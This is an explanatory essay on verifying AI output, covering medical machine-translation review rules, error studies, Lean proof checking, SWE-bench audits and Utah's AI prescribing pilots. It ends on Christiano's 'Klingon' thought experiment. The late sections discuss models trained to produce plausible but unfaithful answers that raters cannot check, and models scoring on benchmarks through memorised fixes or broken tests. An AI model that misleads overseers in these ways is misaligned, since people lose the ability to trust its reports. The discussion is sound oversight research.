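A mistranslation that doubles the dose of a blood thinner could easily do enough harm to justify a check by a qualified person, but a mistake in a parking notice almost certainly couldn't. Much of the difference is whether the harm can be undone. A patient who arrives on the wrong day can get another appointment, but correcting a dose the next day doesn't undo an overdose. The number of readers matters too, because one check of a leaflet protects everyone who reads it.

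Institutions seldom know p or d, so most of their rules depend on what a text is for.

### Rules for hospitals, immigration offices and courts

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. One of the regulations under it, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English, "when accuracy is essential", or when the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". A discharge sheet probably meets all three conditions. Slator quotes the health department as reasoning, in an earlier version of the rule, that some automatic translation can cause "very serious misunderstandings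 and adverse consequences for medical documents".

The requirement still stands. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 version of the rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The ruling did not affect the paragraph on machine translation, and a Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

The regulations define a qualified translator by proven proficiency in both languages, accurate and impartial work, and adherence to translators' ethics. They don't require a certificate, so the clinic's pharmacist could qualify, but the clinic would need better evidence of her proficiency than her word. The rule also doesn't specify how long a review should take, so a hospital could technically comply with a very hasty one.

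American immigration rules take a simpler approach. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), anyone who submits a foreign-language document must include a full, certified English translation, whether the document is a school report or a record of torture. The rule doesn't mention machine translation, but a person must still certify a machine's output.

In US federal courts, Rule 604 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear to make a true translation. The American Bar Association cautions courts against machine translation in its standards on language access, first published in 2012. A New York court still used Google Translate in 2017 to confirm statements in Polish documents, because the plaintiffs had supplied no translation.

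Britain's National Health Service (NHS) relies more on advice. NHS England's 2018 guidance for primary care, which includes family doctors, advises against machine translation. Some NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, say they don't use it at all.

### What staff do

Many British staff use machine translation anyway. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Nunes Vieira, 2024) reports a survey of 2,520 professionals, 829 of whom had used it at work. Of these 829, 78% had used it in frontline tasks or for public information, and 58% had used their own devices. Workplace training had never mentioned machine translation to 72% of them, yet 15% said it was their employer's recommended procedure. They most often translated from English into Polish, a language few of them knew.

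One pharmacy technician used machine translation to advise a patient about doses after an operation. A social worker used it to translate an assessment of a disabled child into Polish, and said she would encourage colleagues to do the same. A trainee clinical psychologist, a native English speaker with some French, used it to write to patients in Vietnamese and Polish. Machine translation can get the specialist vocabulary of mental health work badly wrong. In late 2024, Google Translate turned "to section you", the British phrase for detaining someone under the Mental Health Act, into Portuguese that meant "to dry you".

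The respondents came from a paid online panel, so the figure of a third may not hold for all British frontline staff. Most were very satisfied, and none described a death or similar catastrophe caused directly by machine translation. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who can't read Polish wouldn't necessarily know what a patient had misunderstood.

Some of these uses are hard to excuse as emergencies. *AI Translation in UK Public Services*, the Chartered Institute of Linguists' account of a parliamentary meeting in June 2025, reports that NHS staff had machine-translated written consent forms. A hospital uses the same form many times, so it could pay a translator once. Federico Federici, a professor at University College London, told the meeting about cancer advice in which "Don't stay at home if you develop a fever" became "Do stay at home". Following that instruction could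 kill a patient whose treatment has weakened their immune system.

### Harm in police and asylum cases

In 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, for permission to search his car. The Spanish translation was closer to "Can I find the car?" The trooper found drugs, but a federal judge excluded the evidence in 2018 because the driver had not clearly consented. Also in 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post in which he had written "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". According to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

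The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on an Afghan woman whose asylum claim an American court had rejected. She had told interviewers that she experienced one event alone, but in her written statement other people seemed to be with her. A Pashto translator later found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

These cases show how a small error can do serious damage once an official acts on it, though not how often machine translation leads to a wrongful arrest or a rejected claim. The police released the construction worker within hours, but an asylum seeker may have to find a lawyer and a translator before anyone rechecks the pronouns, and a government could deport her before that happens.

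### Error rates in discharge instructions

Researchers have studied machine-translated discharge instructions for years, at first mostly with Google Translate. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked 20 bilingual volunteers to judge translations of 20 common instructions in seven languages. The translations kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of 400 judgements, ranging from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. One Armenian version advised patients to take an anti-tank missile for pain, an instruction nobody would follow. A more dangerous Chinese version replaced Coumadin, a blood thinner, with "soybean", so a patient whose Coumadin level was too high would read that they should stop taking soybean.

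Taira and colleagues also summarise a 2019 study by Elaine Khoong and colleagues, in which professional translators found 8% of Google's Spanish translations and 19% of its Chinese ones inaccurate, and judged 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese translations potentially harmful. *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (Gotkine, 2024) reports on a study that also tested a language model, using 20 standard instructions for children's conditions. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese, but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

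Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) made the most informative comparison of machine and human translation in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families and divided them into 148 sections. Professional translators and a Microsoft neural system each translated every section into four languages. Other translators then scored the translations without knowing which were machine-made. The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation system partly because its staff feared that a language model would hallucinate.

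The table shows the share of sections and of whole instruction sheets that had at least one error the scorers thought could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections, professional | Sections, machine | Sheets, professional | Sheets, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 41% | 38% | 82% |
| Simplified Chinese | 20% | 52% | 59% | 88% |
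| Somali | 13% | 92% | 32% | 97% |

This standard covers more than critical errors. It includes translating "changes in sensation" after surgery as "changes in poetry", which would confuse a parent but probably wouldn't injure a child. It also includes leaving out an instruction to take rescue medicine and calling a feeding tube a "test tube". In Spanish, the difference between 12% and 24% of sheets was not statistically significant, but 34 sheets are too few to rule out a real difference of that size.

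Well over a third of the professionally translated Vietnamese sheets contained an error that mattered, so a hospital can't assume a sheet is safe just because a professional has worked on it. Reviewing the machine's Somali output would have meant rewriting nearly every sheet, so the hospital might as well have asked for a new translation.

Studies of language models report fewer dangerous errors. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), two physicians and two medical interpreters assessed 100 real instructions that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had translated into Spanish. One reviewer marked down one translation for rendering "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, but the team decided the term was acceptable, which left no unacceptable translations. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as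 3%.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on translating four instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Medical translators found potentially harmful errors in some of Copilot's and Google's Albanian and Portuguese translations, and none in ChatGPT-4's. But ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations. A system that makes a potentially harmful error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7% chance of making none in 12.

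Kong and colleagues found that both ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate performed worse in Russian than in Spanish or Chinese. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, puts their Russian accuracy at about 89% of sentences for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. Kong and colleagues also found a potentially harmful error in up to 6% of instruction sets.

Carreras Tartak's and Wu's studies of discharge sheets came out in 2026 but tested models from 2024. Developers have since replaced those models several times, and the current ones probably make fewer errors.

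The American rule requires the same review for Spanish and Somali, and for an untested system and one with 3,000 clean checks. This could waste much of translators' time on Spanish sheets. In the rule's defence, an inspector can easily check whether a translator reviewed a sheet, but would struggle to judge whether a hospital's track record was sound, and that record could become outdated when the model next changed. If the rule relaxed the review for proven systems, someone independent would need to decide what counted as proof.

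### Could a program choose what to review?

A hospital could save time if a program identified the translations most likely to need correction. *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 310 German radiology reports that DeepL had translated into English in January 2026. Eight radiologists scored and corrected the translations. All eight read the same 30 reports, and each remaining report had one reader.

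About 65% of the scores were good or excellent, and 11% were poor or unusable. Some errors were hard to spot from the English alone. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a familiar diagnosis that an English-speaking doctor would have no reason to question.

The researchers then tried to predict which of the 30 shared reports needed review, meaning that at least one radiologist had rated them poor or worse. They scored each automatic method by how likely it was to rank a randomly chosen report that needed review above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. The methods, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, scored between 0.51 and 0.65, and none did significantly better than guessing.

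The test used only thirty reports, and the radiologists' own scores were an unreliable target, with agreement of only 0.078 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their corrections were much more alike, partly because they all started from the same draft and left most of it unchanged. A program trained on these corrections did better at finding the phrases that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed, with a score of 0.73. That could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it is not good enough to justify sending out the remaining text unread.

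### Reviewers in a hurry

All these rules assume that the reviewer will notice the error. There is little direct evidence on how well reviewers do this under time pressure. Seibold and colleagues gave each radiologist only 65 reports and let them work at their own pace, take breaks and revise their answers. A pharmacist who must read forty sheets before her shift ends has a harder job. In Phelan's study, a quick reading misled even a trained grader.

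A hurried reviewer probably misses fluent errors more than any other kind, especially if she stops comparing each sentence with the English. After hundreds of good sheets, she may also start to expect the next one to be right.

A clinic with a fixed budget has to choose between checking every translated sheet quickly and checking some of them carefully. At ten minutes each, 10,000 sheets a year would take 1,667 hours. Suppose the clinic has only 500 hours of a pharmacist's time, and 50 of the sheets contain a critical error. If she spends three minutes on every sheet and catches 40% of the errors, 30 sheets with critical errors reach patients. If she instead spends ten minutes on each of the 3,000 sheets with the riskiest instructions, which contain 35 of the 50 errors, and catches 80% of those, she finds 28 and 22 reach patients.

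The catch rates are invented, but the clinic can measure its own by planting errors in sheets that the reviewer reads at each speed. If checking fewer sheets carefully proves safer, an American clinic still can't leave the other 7,000 unreviewed. It has to find more hours for review or reduce how much new text needs it.

### When there is no translator

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Most hospitals can't get written translations quickly enough to give these patients before they go home. Martos and colleagues report that a translation may arrive within two hours in exceptional cases but more commonly takes days. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received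 discharge instructions in that language.

The best argument against a strict review rule is that a hospital that follows it but can't find a reviewer may give the patient a sheet in English, which can also lead to harm. At the parliamentary meeting, the doctor Stephen Hibbs described a bone marrow transplant patient who died partly because of a misunderstanding about medication, complicated by a language barrier.

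Suppose that 200 of the clinic's 10,000 patients a year would make a dangerous mistake if they had only English instructions. An unchecked translation system that misled 50 patients a year would be much safer than no translation. But if it misled 1,000, as a poor system might in a language with little training data, the patients would be better off with the English instructions. The argument for unchecked translation depends on knowing roughly how good the system is in that language, and a hospital without translators often doesn't know this.

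Hospitals also have an alternative to giving the patient only an English sheet or an unchecked translation. Most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone even when they can't get a written translation. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English sheet, having the interpreter explain it aloud, and asking the patient to repeat the plan before the call ends. The patient still goes home without written instructions they can read, which is a real drawback for someone taking five medicines, but they have heard an accurate version and had a chance to ask questions.

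Sometimes no interpreter is available either. In an emergency that threatens someone's safety, the American regulation lets a hospital temporarily use an unqualified adult or a child to interpret, provided that a qualified interpreter later confirms what was said. Its paragraph on machine translation contains no similar exception. Guidelines written for the government of Victoria, in Australia, allow unedited machine translation in emergencies, but only as a last resort and with precautions such as simplifying the source text first. That seems a sensible compromise when people would otherwise be unable to communicate, as long as a translator's routine absence, such as in the evening, doesn't count as an emergency.

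### A rule for the clinic

The clinic can reduce the number of sheets that need review by having its templates professionally translated in advance. In Martos and colleagues' sample, 27 of the 34 instructions came from templates. Federici calls translating such predictable texts "preventative translation", as opposed to translation for an immediate need. If the clinic uses 60 templates of about 300 words, professional translation at 20 cents a word would cost $3,600 per language. Even if it paid the same again for a second translator to revise them, it would spend much less than it would on reviewing thousands of nearly identical sheets. Staff would have to stop editing the templates freely, because any change to the English would need a matching change in the translation.

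The remaining lines differ between patients, such as doses, dates and warnings about a particular condition. A qualified translator should check all of these against the English before the patient leaves, because they contain most of what could cause irreversible harm. If the pharmacist does this, the clinic should first test her translation skills and keep the result, and should limit how many sheets she reviews per hour.

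When no reviewer is available, the nurse should call an interpreter and go through the English sheet with the patient. If she can't reach one and the patient can't safely wait, she could hand over the machine translation with the English, explain that nobody has checked the translation, and arrange for the pharmacist to read it first thing in the morning and phone the patient about any error. In the United States, the clinic should get legal advice before allowing nurses to hand out unchecked translations. Even where the law allows it, if the drug could do serious harm overnight, the nurse should instead keep the patient at the clinic until someone can explain the dose.

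A clinic can send out machine-translated parking notices with only occasional spot checks. Appointment letters need more care, because an error could make a patient miss a scan, which may delay a cancer diagnosis. The clinic could have a translator prepare a template once and have a computer fill in the date and time as numerals, which need no translation.

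## Applying the same steps to AI work that specialists can check

The clinic needs a program to fill in the date and time on each appointment letter, and a language model could write it. Most of the staff can't read code, so they would again depend on AI output they can't judge.

The University of Edinburgh article *Future of AI*, which The Conversation first published in March 2025, treats machine translation as a preview of other AI. Google Translate was using a language model trained on trillions of words by 2007, and researchers developed the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, for translation in 2017. Despite this head start, translation quality was still very uneven in 2025. Translations between English and Spanish were often flawless, but those between many other languages contained serious errors, and Google supported only 249 of the world's roughly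 7,000 languages. The article predicted that language models would likewise be excellent at a few tasks, mediocre at others and unreliable at the rest, because their training data cover most tasks poorly, just as they do most languages.

A further difficulty with general-purpose AI is that nobody has a good list of the tasks its training data cover. A nurse can guess that a translation system will be worse in Dinka than in Spanish, because there is so little Dinka text online. But someone who asks a chatbot to check a lease under Scottish law can't easily tell whether its training data included thousands of similar leases or none.

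The article predicted little benefit from the usual remedies, such as training models on text they had generated themselves, because these had improved translation only a little. That prediction now looks too pessimistic for programming and mathematics. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This is probably partly because a computer can run a program or check a proof. Developers can therefore have a model attempt a problem many times and train it on the successful attempts, without anyone writing more examples. They have no equally reliable way to check a translation into Dinka. The warning about coverage still applies, because a model that programs very well may be poor at reading leases.

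### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematician can read a long proof from a language model, but doing so might take her months, and she could miss a false step in a well-written argument. A proof checker can do most of this work for her. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from results it has already checked. With Lean, a widely used proof checker, the procedure has three steps:

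1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. The AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checks every step.

The kernel checks every step of a proof rather than a sample, even if there are 20,000, typically in minutes or hours of computer time. The mathematician doesn't need to know which model wrote the proof, whether the vendor changed the model last night, or how it did on other problems. Even if a system got 99 proofs wrong and one right, she could rely on the right one.

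Translators have nothing like this, because nobody has formal rules for deciding whether a Spanish sentence means the same as an English one.

The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for specialists to inspect. They can run an important proof through a second checker written by another team. They should also look for hidden assumptions, since Lean lets an author add an axiom or leave a gap to fill in later. This check takes seconds because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

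The harder job is confirming that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose she wants a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. The statement should be that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. If the AI system instead writes "p or p + 2 is prime", the statement follows easily from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and the mathematician might mistakenly announce that she had proved the far harder theorem.

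Writing a theorem in Lean is therefore a kind of translation, and somebody who reads both languages has to check it. But she has much less to read than the clinic's pharmacist. If the statement and its new definitions are 60 lines long and the proof is 20,000, she needs to read only the 60. She can also test a definition on easy cases. Lean should confirm that 11 and 13 count as a pair and that 13 and 15 don't. If the definition used "or" instead of "and", 13 and 15 would count, and she would find the mistake.

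A checked proof can still be useless outside mathematics. An AI system might prove that a dosing formula follows from certain assumptions about how kidneys clear a drug, but a doctor would still have to know whether those assumptions hold for her patient.

### Hidden tests for software

Programmers can use proof checkers too, but first they have to state formally everything the program should do, and few companies do this for ordinary software. Most rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. For example, a test of the clinic's program might check that a patient who leaves on 3 March and should return in two weeks gets an appointment on 17 March.

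A computer can rerun hundreds of tests after every change at almost no cost, so the clinic can check the program it will use as well as the model's past work. But the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The program could pass 200 of them and still print the wrong date in a leap year. The staff would notice some faults while using the program, as the owner of Goldman's air conditioner would. They would notice an appointment booked for a Sunday, but probably not that the program had saved patients' names where strangers could read them.

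AI developers also use tests to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks of AI programming, resembles WMT's hidden translation test. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects, and each is based on a fault report or request that programmers had already dealt with. The model gets the report or request, along with the code as it was before programmers changed it. It writes a change without seeing the tests, and passes only if the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else that the tests cover. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers vetted the problems, with three working separately on each, but estimates that 5–10% are still faulty.

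That estimate was probably too low. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, even if the 362 problems outside the audit had no faults. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, so faulty problems could account for most of the failures.

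Many of the faulty tests rejected good work. One required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a working change that used another name would fail. BLEU penalises good translations in a similar way. The clinic could easily write a test like this. If a patient leaves on 31 January and should return in a month, the program could reasonably print 28 February or 3 March. A test that accepted only one date would reject a sensible program, so the staff would have to decide which date they meant.

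The benchmark also suffered from contamination. The projects publish both the fault reports and the programmers' fixes, which is like publishing source texts with their reference translations. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification code. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, though its audit didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

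OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. It estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, but the best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed a good number of broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Weak tests are more dangerous for a buyer than strict ones because they make a system look better than it is.

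Code can also pass a sound test and still be poor work. It might be needlessly complicated or ignore a project's conventions, which makes later mistakes more likely. Latent Space (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that many changes that passed SWE-bench would not be good enough to merge into a project's main code.

Cognition, which sells an AI programmer, built its FrontierCode benchmark around whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge the model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written criteria, which cover style and the project's conventions as well as whether the code works. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026.

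Asking what a maintainer would accept is more like having a pharmacist read a discharge sheet than counting shared words. It is also slower and more open to dispute, because two good maintainers may disagree about style. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, and Epoch AI rated the quality of version 1.1 "Not enough info". The clinic would benefit from taking the same approach on a small scale, by having a programmer read the appointment program once and then running its own tests after every change.

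### An AI system that prescribes acne treatment

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Adults in Utah use the system through an app called Nolla Derm. Patients answer questions about their health and scan their faces, and the app calculates an acne severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The app can then choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

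Physicians check less of the system's work as its record grows. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
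3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human.

Accounts differ on the timing of the reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third, while ABC News reports that second-stage reviews happen "at least weekly". More frequent reviews would let a physician correct a mistake sooner, but they wouldn't change how much evidence 500 reviews provide.

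To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The table shows the error rates the reviews could rule out at 95% confidence. It assumes one prescription per patient and counts the first 100 patients among the 500. If the second stage instead covers 500 patients in addition to the first 100, the 0.6% in the table becomes 0.5%.

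| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Upper limit if physicians find no errors | Upper limit if agreement is exactly 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| Through the 500th patient | 500 | 0.6% | 7% |
| One month's sample, if the app issues 1,000 prescriptions | 100 | 3% | 10% |

The third column comes from the rule of three. The last column shows how much weaker the evidence is if Nolla only just meets its target. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the long-run rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. A system that physicians disagreed with 7% of the time would have a fair chance of passing the first stage:

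P(at most 5 disagreements in 100) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.07^k × 0.93^(100 − k) ≈ 0.29, with k running from 0 to 5

The target is also lower than the performance Nolla already claims. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. But with only 100 patients, a system with exactly 96% agreement would still fail the first stage about one time in five.

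Two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams, so disagreement doesn't always mean error. The first stage could help because two physicians review each case, which lets Utah measure how often they disagree with each other. But if they see the app's recommendation before deciding for themselves, they may approve treatments they wouldn't have chosen. It would be better to have them prescribe for some patients without seeing the app's choice. Both physicians could also miss the same problem if a patient forgot to mention an allergy.

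The severity of each disagreement matters more than the percentage. Doctors generally avoid retinoids, a common type of acne drug, in pregnancy. Recommending one to a pregnant patient would count as a single disagreement, and so would choosing a slightly weak cream. Utah has information about severity from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. A status report after about three months, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, puts the reported disagreements in categories from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

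That report also mentions no serious safety incidents. But a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request at that point, so the clean record reflects the work of both the AI system and the practitioner. The disagreements are better evidence of what the system would have done alone.

Utah set stricter targets for Legion, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Four disagreements in the first group, the most the target allows, would still be compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of about 3.6%. Nine in the second, again the most allowed, would be compatible with about 1.6%. For Doctronic, physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. This is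 like keeping a separate count for each language in machine translation.

Nolla could keep separate counts for different groups of patients. For example, redness can be harder to see in photographs of dark skin. If one patient in 20 had dark skin, a group of 500 would include about 25 such patients. Even if all 25 prescriptions were right, the reviews would rule out only error rates above about 11% for patients with dark skin.

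### Whether the reviews should become rarer

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in pilots designed this way, human review becomes episodic rather than continuous. It is right about the design, but hospitals also train doctors by reviewing their work less as evidence builds up. The objection is strongest if the remaining reviews can't detect a decline in performance.

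Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and its error rate rises to 3%. A sample of 100 would include at least one error 95% of the time. If the rate rose only to 1%, the sample would miss the errors 37% of the time. If the app issued just 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would be 20 cases, and finding no errors in them would rule out only error rates above about 14%. Utah could fix this by setting a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

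More review costs money, and the service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At five minutes a case, a physician would need 83 hours a month to review all 1,000 prescriptions, compared with about eight for the sample. Reviewing only the sample seems reasonable for mild acne, because most mistakes would do little lasting harm, but the sample would be much too small for a system that prescribed blood thinners.

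Patients can also provide some evidence, which readers of a translation usually can't. They can see whether their skin improves, and they would probably notice a bad rash. This evidence is limited because acne sometimes clears up without treatment, and a patient can't easily tell whether the condition was something else, such as rosacea.

Some doctors object to the comparison with a medical career. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, whom Sunil quotes, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but they want standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who pass examinations and train for years before getting a licence. Utah's medical licensing board also challenged the Doctronic pilot, but the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state declined to suspend it, partly because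 licensed physicians were still overseeing the system.

An examination would test cases that may be missing from the staged record. The first 500 patients may include nobody who is pregnant or has a rare allergy, but examiners could write dozens of such cases in an afternoon. The clinic's test suite uses the same approach for reversed instructions. Utah could require a system to pass a hidden set of difficult cases before its first patient and again after each new version.

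Nolla at least bears some of the risk, because its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. A patient harmed by the app is therefore in a better position than a clinic that pastes a discharge sheet into a free translation website. The contract also requires every party to sign any change to Nolla's protocol. This requirement would protect the track record only if a new model counted as a change to the protocol and physicians then restarted their counts.

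### How far each kind of work meets the three conditions

| Work | Can somebody competent check it? | Does the checked work resemble the work relied on? | Has the system stayed the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes, completely, once a specialist confirms the statement | They are the same work | Irrelevant |
| Software | Partly, through tests and code review | Closely for a company's own tests, often poorly for public benchmarks | Matters for benchmark scores, less for code that has its own tests |
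| Acne prescriptions | Mostly, though physicians depend on the patient's photos and answers | Closely for common cases, less so for unusual patients | Essential once physicians review only a sample |

Unknown gaps in training data, a concern raised in the University of Edinburgh article, matter least for formal proofs. A model will probably fail on a problem unlike any it has seen, but the checker will reject the faulty proof. With prescriptions, a gap could harm a patient before anyone notices, so it makes sense for Utah to limit the app to one condition and a short list of treatments. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limits, and a physician's approval of its advice on acne would be poor evidence that its advice on chest pain is sound.

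Users can sometimes ask for output in a form that is easier to check. If the clinic wants to know how many patients missed appointments last year, it could paste 10,000 records into a chatbot and ask for the total, but someone would have to count the records again to check it. If it asks for a spreadsheet formula instead, a staff member can read the formula in a minute and test it on 20 records she has counted herself.

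## AI output that nobody can check, and systems that respond to being tested

A staff member can test the spreadsheet formula because she can count 20 records herself. Verification and track records both require somebody or something able to judge the work. If nobody can judge even one example of a system's work, the clinic cannot apply its methods.

### A language without bilingual speakers

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which people have plenty of English text and plenty of text in an alien language, which he called Klingon. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. Developers train a language model on all the text until it writes fluently in both. The model has presumably learned a lot about what Klingon words mean, but the developers still have to get it to express that knowledge in English.

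Christiano didn't expect a neat English equivalent for everything. A good answer might be that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog, and that the model is unsure. He was impressed by existing methods of learning to translate without paired texts, but they couldn't explain a difficult phrase to a user in this way, and he saw no reason to think they used everything the model had learned.

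Developers often train language models by having people compare two outputs and rewarding the model for the one they prefer. If the model is translating Klingon and the raters don't know the language, they can only reward English that looks like a good translation. Suppose a Klingon sentence literally means "The river asked my name", an idiom for nearly drowning. A rater choosing between an explanation of the idiom and "The river was high that day" might well choose the second. After thousands of such choices, the model would be better at writing plausible English, whether or not it matched what the model had learned about Klingon. Translation systems trained on metrics can go wrong in the same way, but bilingual judges can discover the problem afterwards.

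Christiano also considered debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose the two models disagree about whether the Klingon word "qapla" refers to a great success or only a minor one. Each can cite passages that use the word, but each passage is weak evidence, and the debaters would first have to agree on what the rest of it means. The models might also be unable to cite the right passages, just as people who speak Spanish well can't list all the sentences from which they learned a word.

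He thought the problem would spread well beyond translation. Most of what a language model has learned came from people, so a developer could in principle hire someone who knows it. That stops working when models learn things no person knows. Suppose a model recommends a business plan because of patterns in more data than anyone could read in a lifetime. The owner may fall behind competitors by ignoring the advice, but after following it can judge the model only by results. Good profits might come from misleading customers in ways the accounts don't show.

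### Explanations that help a person guess the next word

Christiano's tentative remedy uses a second model, a helper that explains Klingon phrases:

1. A person who knows no Klingon sees a Klingon passage with the helper's explanations in English.
2. The person guesses which Klingon word comes next.
3. Developers adjust the helper so that the person's guesses improve.
4. The person uses the helper to judge proposed translations, and the developers train the translator on those judgements.

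This scheme is attractive because anyone can check a guess about the next word by looking at the text. If the helper explained "frog" as "mountain", the person would presumably guess badly.

But a helper can improve the guesses without explaining anything. One commenter imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could supply the word or claim that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the person would guess correctly either way. Developers therefore need to favour helpers that give real explanations, but Christiano, who called the scheme a vague hope, had no credible general way to specify this.

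Another commenter suggested having two models each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary, with a judge deciding which was more useful for translating a random passage. This would avoid arguing about one word at a time. Christiano replied that someone with a Spanish dictionary is still a mediocre translator, and that the best measure of a dictionary's usefulness was again whether it helped people predict the next word. The same commenter proposed asking the model to complete a sentence such as "The researchers analyzed the phrase and concluded it roughly means". Christiano answered that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude, which could be less than the model had learned.

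He conceded that he had been slightly too pessimistic about translation, where a crude preference for helpers that mostly explain what terms mean might be good enough. An equivalent for a business plan is harder to identify.

### Why a wrong translator might give itself away

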